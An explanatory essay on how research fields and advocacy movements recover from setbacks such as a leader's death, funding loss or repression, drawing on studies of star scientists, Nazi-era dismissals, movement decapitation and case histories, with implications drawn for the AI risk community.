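# How Advocacy and Research Communities Recover After a Major Setback, and What This Implies for AI Risk Work

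## What a setback is and how recovery is measured

A setback, or shock, is a sudden loss of people, money, credibility or political access that a community did not choose. Research fields and activist groups have both had many. For example, a field's best-known scientist dies young, a foundation changes its priorities, a patient dies in a clinical trial, or an election brings in a government that refuses to talk to a movement. Sociologists of science and scholars of social movements study the years that follow, and economists have studied a similar problem in recessions. Recovery also matters to people in AI risk work, meaning research, policy work and advocacy that aim to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, because their community is young and has already had several setbacks.

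### Fields, movements and organisations

Most of these research communities are far smaller than a discipline such as biology. Researchers who study publication data call a community of this size a specialty. *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications* (2019) defines a specialty, following Morris and van der Veer Martens, as a self-organised network of researchers who work on the same topics, attend the same conferences, read and cite one another and publish in the same journals. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, put the core of a specialty at around 100 researchers. If he was roughly right, a specialty loses a tenth of its core when a closure drives out ten of these researchers, but the loss would not be visible in figures for the whole discipline.

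Social movements have no agreed definition. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, defined a movement as a set of opinions in a population that favour changing some part of society or the way it distributes rewards. They defined a movement organisation as a formal organisation that identifies its goals with those preferences and tries to achieve them. In their example, the American civil rights movement, a large part of the population wanted justice for black Americans, and organisations such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and the Congress of Racial Equality worked for it. Diani, in *The Concept of Social Movement*, instead defined a movement as a network of informal interaction among people, groups and organisations that take the same side in a political or cultural conflict and share an identity.

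The choice of definition matters after a setback. Under McCarthy and Zald's definition, if every civil rights organisation had gone bankrupt but nobody's opinions had changed, the movement would have stayed the same size. Diani's definition would count the same bankruptcies as the loss of much of the movement. McCarthy and Zald separated the movement from its organisations to allow for organisations growing or shrinking for reasons other than how many people share the aim. The separation also makes recovery easier to measure, since organisations have payrolls and accounts, while opinions are recorded only when somebody runs a poll.

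Research fields and social movements can be treated together because they depend on similar resources and so can lose similar things. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014) is an interview with a sociologist who supports this comparison. Frickel and his co-author Neil Gross argued in 2005 that new schools of thought in science behave much like social movements, and do better when they have research funding, jobs, prestige and places where members can spend time with possible recruits. They drew these propositions from case studies and offered them as a starting point, without testing them systematically. Frickel also told Muehlhauser that the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken, and that ideas win when their champions organise support. The narrower point about shared resources doesn't depend on that claim.

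### Four things to lose

The EBSCO reference article *Social Movement Theory* divides a movement's resources into material ones, such as funding and people, and non-material ones, such as legitimacy and social networks. Material losses are easier to see.

A central figure is a person on whom many others depend for ideas, contacts, money or a public voice. Losing that person does damage because others depend on them, and fame is a poor guide to how much they do. Losing a celebrated scientist whose former students all hold their own grants may do less harm than losing an organiser who is unknown outside the community but kept all its contacts in one address book.

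Two financial measures matter. Funding concentration is the share of a field's money that comes from its largest source. Runway is how long an organisation can maintain its present spending before its reserves run out. Suppose a group spends $1 million a year, receives $600,000 of it from one foundation and has $900,000 in the bank. If the foundation leaves, the group runs $600,000 short each year and has 18 months of runway. It can keep its full staff for most of that time, even as its reserves run down.

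Credibility is outsiders' belief that a community's claims are sound and its people honest. Donations alone can't restore it. Political access depends on people the community doesn't control, so an election can shut out a group that has done nothing wrong. In *Changing Political Opportunity*, Gornick and Meyer write that scholars call the resources and obstacles around activists the "structure of political opportunities" but differ on how to define and measure it, which makes a loss of access easy to claim but hard to prove.

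One event often takes away several of these resources together, since each helps to bring in the others. A leader may also be the person who raises the money and knows the ministers, so a group whose leader dies can lose funding and political access too. A scandal gives officials a reason to stop returning calls and donors a reason to leave. McCarthy and Zald observed that much of a movement's support can come from outsiders who won't benefit from its success, and that some of those who provide money or labour may have no commitment to its values. Such supporters presumably have the least reason to stay through a bad year. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, AI risk work lost a large donor and some of its reputation in the same week. Because such losses come together, a single case rarely shows how much of a slow recovery after a scandal is due to the missing grants and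 how much to the disgrace.

### The old size and the old path

People use "recovery" to mean two things. Recovery to level is a return to the size or output the community had just before the setback. Recovery to trend, which is much harder, is a return to the size or output it would have reached without the setback.

Suppose that a field of size S loses a share d at one stroke, which leaves (1 − d)S. If it then grows at a rate r a year, its size after t years is (1 − d)S(1 + r)^t. Set that equal to S, take logarithms, and the time to the old level is

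t(level) = ln(1/(1 − d)) / ln(1 + r)

For recovery to trend the target moves. Had nothing happened, a field that was growing at a rate g would have reached S(1 + g)^t. Setting the two paths equal gives

t(trend) = ln(1/(1 − d)) / (ln(1 + r) − ln(1 + g))

This has a solution only if r is greater than g, so a field that merely resumes its old growth rate never returns to its old path.

If a field that grows 20% a year loses 40% of its people and then keeps growing at 20%, it regains its old size in about 2.8 years. But it stays at 60% of the size it would have been without the loss. After a decade it is 3.7 times its pre-shock size, instead of 6.2 times. It also reaches each later size 2.8 years late, and for a community working against a deadline, that delay is probably a more useful figure than the shortfall in size. If growth instead rises to 35% after the loss and stays there, the field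 regains its old size in about 1.7 years and its old trend in about 4.3.

Slow-growing fields take much longer to recover. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combined four publication databases and estimated that science as a whole has grown by 4.10% a year, doubling every 17.3 years. At that rate, a field that lost 40% of its size would need almost 13 years to regain it. This figure is rough because the growth rate is for all papers published up to each year, a total that can't shrink, rather than for a field's current size. Under steady exponential growth, the two rates are the same.

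| Share lost | Years to old level at 4.1% growth | Years to old level at 20% growth | Years to old level at 35% growth | Years to a 20% trend at 35% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 40% | 12.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 60% | 22.8 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 80% | 40.1 | 8.8 | 5.4 | 13.7 |

A quick return to its old size is weak evidence that a fast-growing field is resilient, because its existing growth may explain the return.

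To recover to trend, a community must grow faster than usual after a shock, and economies mostly don't. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, used data on a large set of countries and found that the output lost in financial crises, and in some kinds of political crisis, is highly persistent. Civil wars were an exception, with a partial rebound. Cerra and Saxena (2018), in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, extended the finding to recessions of all types. Growth returns to its long-run rate, but not to the faster rate needed to bring output back to its old path. Their earlier figures for lasting losses were 5% of output after a balance of payments crisis, 10% after a banking crisis and 15% when both struck together. A small research field can grow at rates that no country could, but until a case shows otherwise, the sensible starting assumption seems to be that its growth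 will resume without making up the lost ground.

The trend itself is a guess, and it can be too high or too low. Bornmann and colleagues discuss an old thesis from Derek de Solla Price, a pioneer of the measurement of science, that growth is exponential at first and then slows as it nears a limit on people and capital. A young field that grew 20% a year might have been about to slow down anyway, in which case extrapolating that rate would overstate the damage from the shock. Expectations from just before a crash are no more reliable, since Cerra and Saxena found strong evidence of over-optimism about growth ahead of financial crises.

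The opposite mistake is to redraw the trend afterwards. Cerra and Saxena point out that the gap between actual and potential output in the United States closed partly because economists revised potential output down to meet the actual figure. Fitting a smooth curve through a field's good and bad years together hides part of the loss in the same way. It's better to estimate the trend from data before the shock and state how uncertain that estimate is.

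Redirection is a lasting change in what a community works on, who does the work, or how they do it, whether or not the community's size recovers. Growth formulas don't measure it, because a field's headcount can return to trend with different people working on a different problem. The EA Forum's entry *Movement collapse*, written for effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good), counts a movement as collapsed if it becomes extinct or otherwise loses most of its potential, so a community could collapse by that standard even while its payroll grew.

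### What can be counted

The usual measures of recovery are papers, staff, members, money and laws. Papers lag behind funding, so a field can publish steadily for a year or two after its grants have ended. Staff counts respond sooner. Analysts usually give them in full-time equivalents (FTEs), in which two half-time employees count as one, but these counts tend to miss people who do the work under another label. Membership is easy to claim. One large gift can double funding in a year. Laws depend on many actors besides the movement that asked for them, so a bill may pass when the group behind it has hardly any staff left.

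Even a field's membership depends on the method used to define the field. *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications* notes that grouping papers by their citations and grouping researchers by co-authorship can give different pictures of the same specialty. A count of papers could therefore show a recovery that a count of people does not, for instance if outsiders have begun to write on the topic.

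The best-known dispute of this kind is about the American women's movement. Soule, McAdam and colleagues (1999) compared yearly series of movement events and movement organisations from 1956 to 1979 with what Congress did. Researchers who look mainly at protest have tended to see a decline since then. Suzanne Staggenborg and Verta Taylor disagreed in *Whatever Happened to The Women's Movement?* (2006). They found organisations that had lasted and grown, some of them abroad, and feminists at work inside institutions and other movements. In *Premature Obituaries*, Sawer (2010) attributed the many claims that the movement had died partly to databases of protest events, which record demonstrations but miss activism inside institutions. Both readings can be true, since protest may well have fallen while the movement redirected itself. Researchers can't distinguish that from decline with a single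 series, nor can they easily distinguish a dead movement from one in abeyance, which survives at low strength in a hostile climate.

### Vanished groups and earlier declines

Most of the evidence on setbacks comes from case histories, which are biased towards survivors because historians seldom study communities that vanished. More care within a single case can't remove this bias. Christian Davenport wrote in *Understanding the Death of Social Movement Organizations* (2014) that most research deals with successful movements and that almost nobody had studied how movement organisations die. As a hypothetical example, ten groups lose their founders, and seven of them close within two years and their papers are thrown away. A historian studies the three that survive and reports that such groups recover in about four years and that each had a capable deputy ready. The four-year figure describes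 only the survivors, and the deputies may not have mattered, because the seven groups that closed may have had them too.

This survivorship bias can overturn conclusions. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes retested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the answers changed in all three. Even data on every existing case can still be biased if the thing under study affects which cases survive, as Waldner and Smith showed for data sets that cover all countries in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*. The remedy is to start from a list drawn up before the shock and follow every name on it, whatever the outcome.

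The other trap is that the decline may have begun before the shock. This bias is systematic, because fields already in trouble are more likely to suffer setbacks. A funder, for example, is more likely to leave a stalled field than one that is producing many results. Researchers who compare such a field before and after the funder left will attribute the effects of the stall to the departure as well.

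A comparison group deals with this. The researcher looks for similar fields that had been growing or shrinking at the same pace but had no shock, and compares how they did over the same years. Suppose a field published 100 papers a year before it lost its funder and 70 three years later, an apparent loss of 30%. If the comparison fields went from 100 to 85, the shock reduced the field's output by about 18% (70 against 85). If they rose to 120, it reduced output by about 42%. Because the comparison fields also reflect the trend, the researcher doesn't have to extrapolate an old growth rate.

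The method works only if the two groups moved together beforehand and the shock didn't spill over. Spillover is a real concern because scientists who leave a stricken field often join a neighbouring one and raise its figures. It also helps if the timing of the shock was unrelated to the field's health, which is why economists who study star scientists use unexpected deaths. Movements are harder to study this way, since there was no second civil rights movement to compare with the first. Frickel told Muehlhauser that single case studies reveal little about the wider forces that shape an intellectual movement, and asked for explicitly comparative work. Where no comparison exists, a case history needs at least several years of figures from before the event. If the figures were already falling, the event didn't start the decline, though it may have made it steeper.

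## Research fields that lose a leading scientist

When a field loses a leading scientist, it loses things that colleagues can't easily replace, including skills that nobody has written down. Laboratory techniques often remain partly tacit until long after their discovery, and members of a research team learn them from one another at the bench. If only one person can get a difficult method to work, others may not be able to repeat it from the published description. Joint projects also stop, some half finished. A senior scientist may also know journal editors, sit on the panels that award grants, and introduce younger colleagues to both.

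A leading scientist can also keep others out of a field, by blocking their papers and grants or just by being the best-known name on a topic they might otherwise have taken up. In that case, the scientist's death lets newcomers in. It therefore takes data to tell whether a field shrinks or grows after it loses its leader. Economists have studied the question most closely in American medical research, which has good records of papers, grants and jobs.

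### What coauthors lose

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The 112 came from a list of 10,349 elite scientists, about 5% of the profession, selected by grants, citations, patents, prizes and academy membership. Those who died had an average of 47 coauthors each on the faculties of American medical schools. The economists matched these coauthors with scientists who had similar careers but whose own eminent coauthor had lived. They then compared how much the two groups published, giving more weight to papers in journals whose articles attract many citations.

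After the death, coauthors published 5 to 8% less than the comparison group would suggest. The gap widened steadily, became statistically clear after three or four years and showed no sign of closing. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the decline started slowly because coauthors could keep working on the dead scientist's last ideas for a while, and because grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, typically run for three to five years. Grief probably doesn't explain the loss, since the loss kept growing.

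The study also tested several other explanations. If coauthors mainly missed the dead scientist's skills, those in the middle of joint projects should have lost the most. Close and recent collaborators did lose slightly more than casual ones, but the differences could be due to chance. Lost access to money and contacts didn't explain the results any better. Coauthors fared no worse than other coauthors if the dead scientist had ties to NIH grant panels or was among the best funded, or if they were the scientist's former trainees.

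Shared research topics did seem to matter. The quarter of coauthors whose work overlapped most with the dead scientist's lost about 12% of their output, and coauthors of heavily cited scientists lost more than the rest. Working at the same institution made no difference. Coauthors who had only ever appeared in the middle of the author list, where life scientists list minor contributors, had no net loss. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the field had lost a source of ideas, though they call their case circumstantial. Their sample was too small to show that the four quarters really differed, and they had no measure of influence over journal editors. If they are right, a field can't make up for the loss by passing a dead leader's grants and contacts to somebody else.

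### Newcomers after a death

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what the rest of a field does after a leading scientist dies, which a study of coauthors can't show. It covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61, and on average they had published 138 papers and received $16.6 million in NIH grants. About 41% died suddenly and 51% after a long illness. Some in the second group could have prepared successors, but the main results held for each group separately.

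They first defined each scientist's field. They took every paper on which the scientist was last author in the final five years of life, since in the life sciences the last author is normally the head of the laboratory. For each of these papers, an algorithm in PubMed, the American government's database of medical research, found the most similar papers by comparing subject keywords, titles and abstracts, without using citations or collaborations. The papers returned for each one made up a subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist in San Francisco who died in 2003, had 12 such papers and so 12 subfields. One of his papers, on how yeast forms spores, had 72 related articles.

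The 452 scientists had 3,076 subfields between them. To find comparisons, Azoulay and colleagues looked in the same journal and year for papers whose last author was an eminent scientist still living, of similar age, and whose numbers of authors and citations were also similar. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C. They drew subfields around these papers in the same way, which gave them 31,142 controls, and fitted the model

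expected papers per year = exp(β₀ + β₁·After + β₂·After·Treated + age effects + year effects + subfield effect)

"After" switches from 0 to 1 in the year after the death. Each control subfield uses the death year of the subfield it matches. "Treated" equals 1 only for subfields that actually lost their scientist, so β₂ measures the change in those subfields beyond the change in the controls. The percentage effect is 100(e^β₂ − 1).

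Papers by the dead scientist's collaborators fell by 20.7%. Papers by people who had never collaborated with the scientist rose by 8.6% (β₂ = 0.082), the same figure as in Azoulay and colleagues' working paper. NIH grants fell by about 23% for collaborators and rose by about 12% for everyone else. Total papers rose by 5.2%, but that estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be zero. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers in these subfields, so the fall in their output hardly affected the total. These counts exclude the dead scientist's own papers.

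The size of the fall among collaborators is less certain than the size of the rise among others. The National Bureau of Economic Research's 2016 summary of the working paper, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, put the fall at about 40%, twice the figure in the published version.

The treated and control subfields followed similar paths before the deaths. Afterwards, the loss of papers from collaborators and the gain in papers from non-collaborators both grew year by year, and by the fifth year the gain fully offset the loss. In the raw averages, activity in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then declined, but it declined more slowly in the subfields where the scientist had died.

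Most of the newcomers were outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield, not rivals already working in it. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom half showed no clear change. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, but cited newer work and more work from outside it. An index of how far papers displace their predecessors suggested that the newcomers' papers added to existing approaches without overturning them. The citation evidence suggests that this redirection was productive.

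However, the newcomers wrote more in the dead scientist's subfields and correspondingly less on other topics, so their total output did not rise. Part of the gain in those subfields therefore came at the expense of others.

The 20.7% fall covers only collaborators' papers in the dead scientist's subfields, whereas the 5 to 8% fall in *Superstar Extinction* covers everything a coauthor published. The samples and weighting also differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The most likely explanation for the gap is that many collaborators moved to other topics and kept publishing there.

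### What keeps outsiders away

Very few of the 452 scientists had formal power over who could enter their fields. In the five years before their deaths, only three sat on NIH grant panels and another three edited journals. Yet non-collaborators' papers increased more after the deaths of more eminent scientists. They rose by about 13% when the scientist had above-median citations, against 4% for the less cited. When Azoulay and colleagues split the sample by NIH grants received, the figures were about 18% and 1%. They infer that outsiders chose not to compete with a famous scientist until that scientist had died.

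Newcomers did not arrive everywhere. Azoulay and colleagues took the subfields of the more cited scientists and divided them at the median of six characteristics, with these results:

| Characteristic of the subfield before the death | Rise in non-collaborators' papers, low half | Rise in non-collaborators' papers, high half |
|---|---|---|
| Papers cluster tightly around one topic | 22% | 7% |
| Papers cite mostly the subfield's own work | 17% | 10% |
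| Researchers coauthor within a closed circle | 14% | 7% |
| Collaborators write many editorials (a sign of editorial posts) | 16% | 9% |
| Collaborators sit on NIH grant panels | 14% | −8% |
| Collaborators hold a large share of the subfield's NIH grants | 19% | 9% |

In all six rows, more outsiders came in where the remaining insiders were less tightly knit and had less control. These are correlations, and many of the differences could be due to chance. The six measures probably also overlap, since a closed circle of coauthors is likely to share both a topic and its grants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

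It is unclear whether science would do better if its leaders left earlier. The abstract of the working paper came close to saying so, suggesting that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", but the published article describes the implications for social welfare as ambiguous. The largest gains came in subfields where the scientist's own work had been losing momentum, and the comparison covers only the last years of a career, not the decades in which the scientist may have built the field.

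The two studies also share two authors and much of their data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The finding about outsiders comes from one study of one sector, and Azoulay and colleagues leave its extension to other settings to future research.

### Losing people and losing buildings

In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and some departments lost many people almost at once. A decade later, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the two kinds of loss.

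A 10% loss of human capital (scientists) reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, where a standard deviation measures how widely output usually varies. A 10% loss of physical capital (buildings and equipment) reduced it by 0.05. Only the damage from losing scientists persisted in the long run. Money for facilities can therefore repair the loss of buildings and equipment reasonably well, but a university that rebuilds its laboratories after a purge still lacks scientists of the quality it lost.

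Nazi Germany was an extreme setting, and its universities suffered other damage besides dismissals and bombing, but a more recent case supports the same conclusion. *War and Science in Ukraine* reports that 22% of the country's top universities have suffered physical destruction, but attributes most of the fall in research output to the loss of people. It also concludes from earlier research that physical losses are easier to remedy. Because that conclusion presumably relies on Waldinger's work, only the Ukrainian data count as new support.

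*Peer effects in science*, another of Waldinger's papers on the dismissals, followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who kept their jobs did not become less productive after losing colleagues, even very good ones, so it isn't obvious why output stayed low for so long.

Much of the lost output was the work of the scientists who left. The loss lasted, which suggests that universities didn't replace them with equally good scientists. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* found that the quality of a department's faculty mattered a great deal for its PhD students, though not for its professors. A department that loses its best scientists therefore trains weaker graduates, some of whom later compete for its vacant posts. This may also help explain why the damage lasted, although the connection is an inference.

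Professors' productivity depended strongly on the quality of their coauthors, wherever those coauthors worked. *Superstar Extinction* shows the same pattern half a century later in a different country and discipline. The effect of a leading scientist's death on colleagues depended on whether they had collaborated, not on how close their offices were.

The findings on deaths and dismissals are compatible because the studies track different things. *Superstar Extinction* tracks individual scientists, who do worse for years after losing an important coauthor. The 2019 study tracks topics, which anybody with the right skills and some funding can start to write about without waiting for a post to open. Waldinger's study of bombs and dismissals tracks university science, which recovers only by hiring, and the scientists who could restore it can usually get jobs elsewhere. The dismissals also struck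 many universities at once, so they reduced the number of candidates as well as the number of staff. A mass expulsion like this also removes many of the possible outsiders who could take up a topic after a single death.

### Fields with few outsiders

The subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied were tiny, with a median of 58 papers, excluding the star's own, when the star died, so small size alone doesn't make a young field different. But each subfield was part of a huge profession. American medical schools employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, and many of them could move to a neighbouring topic without retraining. They could also apply to the NIH, which had money for the topic even after its best-known researcher died. A young field may have a hundred researchers, few people in neighbouring fields who know its methods, and a main donor who gave because of its leader.

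A small field is also likely to consist largely of people who have worked with its leader, and this changes the arithmetic. Suppose collaborators write a share c of the field's papers, and that the average effects from the life sciences apply. The change in output, leaving out the leader's own papers, is then

change in percent = −20.7c + 8.6(1 − c)

If collaborators write 11% of the papers (c = 11%), as in the life sciences, the field grows by about 5%. The gain falls to zero when their share is about 29%, and above that the field shrinks. The table shows how these results change if fewer outsiders enter the field.

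| Share of papers by collaborators | Outsiders enter at the life-science rate | Outsiders enter at half that rate | No extra outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | +5% | +2% | −2% |
| 30% | 0% | −3% | −6% |
| 50% | −6% | −8% | −10% |
| 80% | −15% | −16% | −17% |

If the leader also wrote a tenth of the field's papers, a 6% fall in everyone else's output means a fall of about 15% for the whole field. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these rates in a small young field. The lower rows with full entry are probably too optimistic, because a field where most people have worked with the leader is likely to be closed in the way that attracted fewer newcomers in the life sciences. But collaborators who can't easily switch to a neighbouring topic may stay, in which case their output in the field would fall by less than 20.7%.

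Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over where research depends on expensive machines, because someone has to grant access to the machines. They checked subfields that rely heavily on clinical trials, the closest medical equivalent, and found effects of similar size, though the sample was too small for much confidence. They suggest that succession may go more smoothly in fields where people work alone or in very small groups. A young theoretical field might therefore be easier to enter than a typical biomedical one, if qualified people want to enter it.

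Whether outsiders know that a field exists may depend partly on its leader. In a mature field, everyone already knows about the topic, and a famous scientist mostly makes it look crowded. In an obscure field, the famous scientist may be the main reason that anyone outside has heard of it. *Superstar Extinction* made the point that stars in general make their area visible to people who might join it and supply those people with new ideas. The later study found that in American biomedicine, stars deterred newcomers more than they attracted them. In a field that most scientists have never heard of, attraction probably matters more, so the leader's death could reduce the number of newcomers.

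Azoulay and colleagues note that gatekeeping could also help a new field build on shared assumptions and methods. For example, researchers who agree on how to measure something can build on one another's results, which may not be possible if each uses a different measure. If the leader dies before the field has settled on its methods, outsiders could bring new ideas but leave the field's work less coherent.

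For a small young field, the life-science results are therefore better evidence of what coauthors lose than of what newcomers will restore. Coauthors' losses depend mainly on how people work together, while recovery through newcomers depends on a large supply of qualified outsiders with their own funding. A field can estimate how vulnerable it is while its leader is still alive by counting how many of its recent papers come from people who have never worked with the leader, and how many of those people have grants the leader didn't help arrange. If both numbers are close to zero, the field probably has nobody ready to take over the work.

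## Advocacy groups that lose a leader

An advocacy group should be able to replace its leader more easily than a research field can replace a scientist whose ideas colleagues relied on. Someone else can learn much of the leader's job, which includes making decisions, raising money, speaking in public and keeping the group's factions working together. A successor can take over some of these tasks much sooner than others.

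### What a successor can take over

The power to make decisions is the quickest to hand over. If a group's rules name a deputy, the deputy can sign contracts and approve plans the next morning. Without such a rule, members must first agree on who has the right to choose a leader, which can take months.

Fundraising takes longer to recover. Donors will usually still send the money they have already promised, so the successor has some time to get to know them. But some donors gave because they trusted the old leader, and they may not renew. Public recognition takes even longer, because journalists and officials tend to call people they already know, even after the board has appointed a new spokesperson.

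Appointing a new leader doesn't make all the factions trust that person. Blattman's *Power vacuums and violence* presents the argument that nationalist leaders often restrain members who want to use violence, and that removing the leader intensifies the competition between those members and their opponents. A peaceful campaign that loses its leader presumably faces a milder version of this conflict, for example between members who want to compromise with a ministry and members who don't.

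Some leaders also make succession harder. Langdon, Sarapu and Wells (2004), in *Targeting the Leadership of Terrorist and Insurgent Movements*, draw on the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charismatic leaders, whose authority comes from their personal qualities rather than their post, so a successor who takes over the post does not inherit that authority. Such leaders may also refuse to delegate for fear that their lieutenants will build their own followings, so the groups that most need a deputy may be the least likely to have one.

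Other groups divide the work from the start. Boudreau and colleagues (2025), in *Leaders in social movements*, describe factory unions in Myanmar in which an elected president and committee negotiate with management, while "line leaders" mobilise the workers and collect their complaints. Many line leaders later become formal leaders. If such a union loses its president, it has candidates the workers already know, although they may have little practice negotiating.

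A group's recovery also depends on how its leader left. A leader who resigns on good terms can spend months introducing the successor to donors, but a sudden death leaves no time for this. After an arrest, members may not want to elect a replacement because the leader might come back. If the leader was disgraced, their introductions may not help the successor, and members may disagree about whether the leader deserved to go.

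### Killings and arrests

Langdon and colleagues, who were master's students in public policy, collected 31 cases since 1750 in which a movement's leader died or was arrested.

| How the movement lost its leader | Cases | Collapsed | Became less radical | Became more radical | Continued with few changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 18 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Arrest | 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Natural death | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

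About half of the movements carried on much as before. Movements collapsed in a third of the cases where the leader was killed and in 18% of those where the leader was arrested, but there are too few cases to show that killing does more damage. If killing and arrest had the same effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear by chance about a third of the time. The cases also overlap, since four of the arrests are from one German group, the Red Army Faction, and one killing in Cameroon appears under two outcomes. Langdon and colleagues add that an assassination often comes with a wider attack on the movement, which may do more harm than the loss of the leader.

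Jenna Jordan's research on terrorist organisations compared groups that lost their leaders with groups that kept them. According to Wilson Quarterly (2010), 70% of the organisations that kept their leaders collapsed, a higher rate than among those whose leaders governments had killed or arrested. Attacks on leaders may invigorate some groups, but governments probably also target the leaders of the strongest groups, which would have lasted longer anyway.

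Most of these movements were armed or religious, so they are a poor guide to a lawful campaign. *Kill a Leader, Murder a Movement?*, a 2007 article by Clifford Bob and Sharon Nepstad, examines whether killing a leader destroys a social movement. It appears to have done so for the Ogoni, a minority people in the oil-producing Niger Delta of Nigeria.

Around 300,000 Ogoni marched peacefully on 4 January 1993 against the pollution of their land by Shell's Nigerian subsidiary. The writer Ken Saro-Wiwa led their organisation, the Movement for the Survival of the Ogoni People, which also sought political autonomy. Shell stopped producing oil there that year. In 1995 the military government tried Saro-Wiwa and other members for inciting the murder of four rival leaders. *From Ethnic to Environmental Conflict* (Bob, 2010) calls the evidence flimsy. The government hanged Saro-Wiwa and eight others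 on 10 November, and the campaign quickly faded.

Demirel-Pegg and Pegg (2015), in *Razed, repressed and bought off*, explain why the executions did not provoke a larger revolt, as the repression of peaceful protesters often does. They name three conditions:

- The government struck before sustained protest had spread to other parts of the delta.
- The repression was extremely brutal.
- The government then bought off or brought into politics the radicals and some of the moderate leaders, who might otherwise have rebuilt the campaign.

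By contrast, the movement hardly suffered when several conservative leaders left in 1993. This suggests the Ogoni could replace some leaders but not all of them at once. The comparison doesn't show how much harm Saro-Wiwa's death did by itself, because the government was also attacking his supporters.

In El Salvador, opposition grew after a gunman killed Archbishop Óscar Romero, the country's best-known critic of the army's violence, while he was saying Mass on 24 March 1980. By October the main guerrilla groups had formed a common front, and the civil war lasted until 1992. The opposition already had unions, peasant leagues, church groups and armed organisations in much of the country, so the first of the three conditions did not hold. As the opposition grew, it also shifted from peaceful protest towards war.

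### Distrust inside the Republic of New Africa

Some studies find that repression reduces dissent, some that it increases dissent, and others that it has no effect. Davenport (2014) argues in *How Social Movements Die* that these studies mostly ignore what happens inside the targeted groups. He examined one such group almost day by day.

The Republic of New Africa began in Detroit in 1968. Its members wanted five American states for a new black nation, a vote among African Americans on whether to join it, and hundreds of millions of dollars in reparations for slavery. Davenport studied the group using about 10,000 pages of documents from police forces and other government agencies, the press and the group itself. He chose five episodes between 1968 and 1971, including two police raids and an internal split, and followed each from two months before it began until two months after it ended.

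*Met Any American Communists Lately?*, the book's introduction, reports that arrests, raids and trials reduced the group's activity only briefly. Large or violent operations weakened the group for longer, but did not end it and sometimes increased support for it. Fear of informers and surveillance did more lasting harm, and Davenport considers its effect in many respects more profound than that of open repression.

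He traces this to two weaknesses that existed before the police acted. The group couldn't deliver the nation it had promised, and its leaders had prepared members for open attacks but not for infiltration. Both failures made members trust the leaders less. Davenport distinguishes between "overwhelming" a group (doing more of what it expects) and "outwitting" it (doing something it hasn't prepared for). He argues outwitting is more disruptive. If police arrest five of a group's 50 members, the other 45 know who has gone and can divide up the work. If the members instead believe five of them are informers but don't know which, they have reason to suspect one another.

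The group's founders, the brothers Gaidi and Imari Obadele, fell out within about a year of its best-known clash with the police. In March 1969 a shooting at New Bethel Baptist Church in Detroit led to a police raid and mass arrests. Davenport writes in a later chapter, *When Separatists Separate*, that the police action rallied black residents around the group. By November a faction had formed. The brothers disagreed about strategy, and in 1970 Imari took a small band of supporters to Jackson, Mississippi, as the African American Intellectual History Society's *Free the Land!* recounts.

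Davenport argues that outside pressure and internal weakness work together, and that pressure destroys a group once its leaders can no longer prepare members for what is coming or keep their trust. The evidence fits but is partly circular, because he measured covert repression largely by members' fear of it, which is hard to separate from the distrust it is supposed to cause. He also admits that the exact causal sequence is difficult to establish. *Free the Land!* treats the conflict with the government as more significant than the one between the brothers. The case is also a single small group whose aims most African Americans did not share, so it shows how distrust can destroy an organisation but not how often it does.

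### Aaron Swartz and Richard Stallman

Two cases from technology involved no campaign of repression against a movement. Aaron Swartz, an American programmer, campaigned for open access (free public access to research papers) and against government control of the internet. In 2010 he helped found the advocacy group Demand Progress, which became prominent in the fight against two copyright bills, SOPA and PIPA. Congress shelved both in January 2012. The magazine Nonprofit Quarterly grouped that victory with Occupy Wall Street and the Arab uprisings as the work of crowds without a clear leader.

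Swartz took his own life on 11 January 2013, aged 26. He was awaiting trial on federal charges of downloading millions of academic articles through the network of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Researchers posted free copies of their papers online in tribute, and in June two members of Congress introduced "Aaron's Law" to narrow the computer crime statute that prosecutors had used against him. The bill never came to a vote, and a second attempt in 2015 failed too.

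The wider campaigns did better. Six weeks after Swartz's death, the White House told the largest federal research agencies to make the papers they funded free to read within a year of publication. In 2022 it told them to end the delay. Demand Progress continued under its executive director, David Segal, and joined the coalition that won strong net neutrality rules in 2015, although a new administration repealed them two years later. The Freedom of the Press Foundation took over software he had helped write to let sources send documents to journalists safely, and it became SecureDrop.

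Aaron Swartz's death probably didn't cause the 2013 open-access policy, because more than 65,000 people had already signed a petition for it the year before. The policy does show that the campaign had other organisers who could carry on without him, though nobody can know how many more projects he would have started. Public sympathy after his death did much less to help pass the bill named after him.

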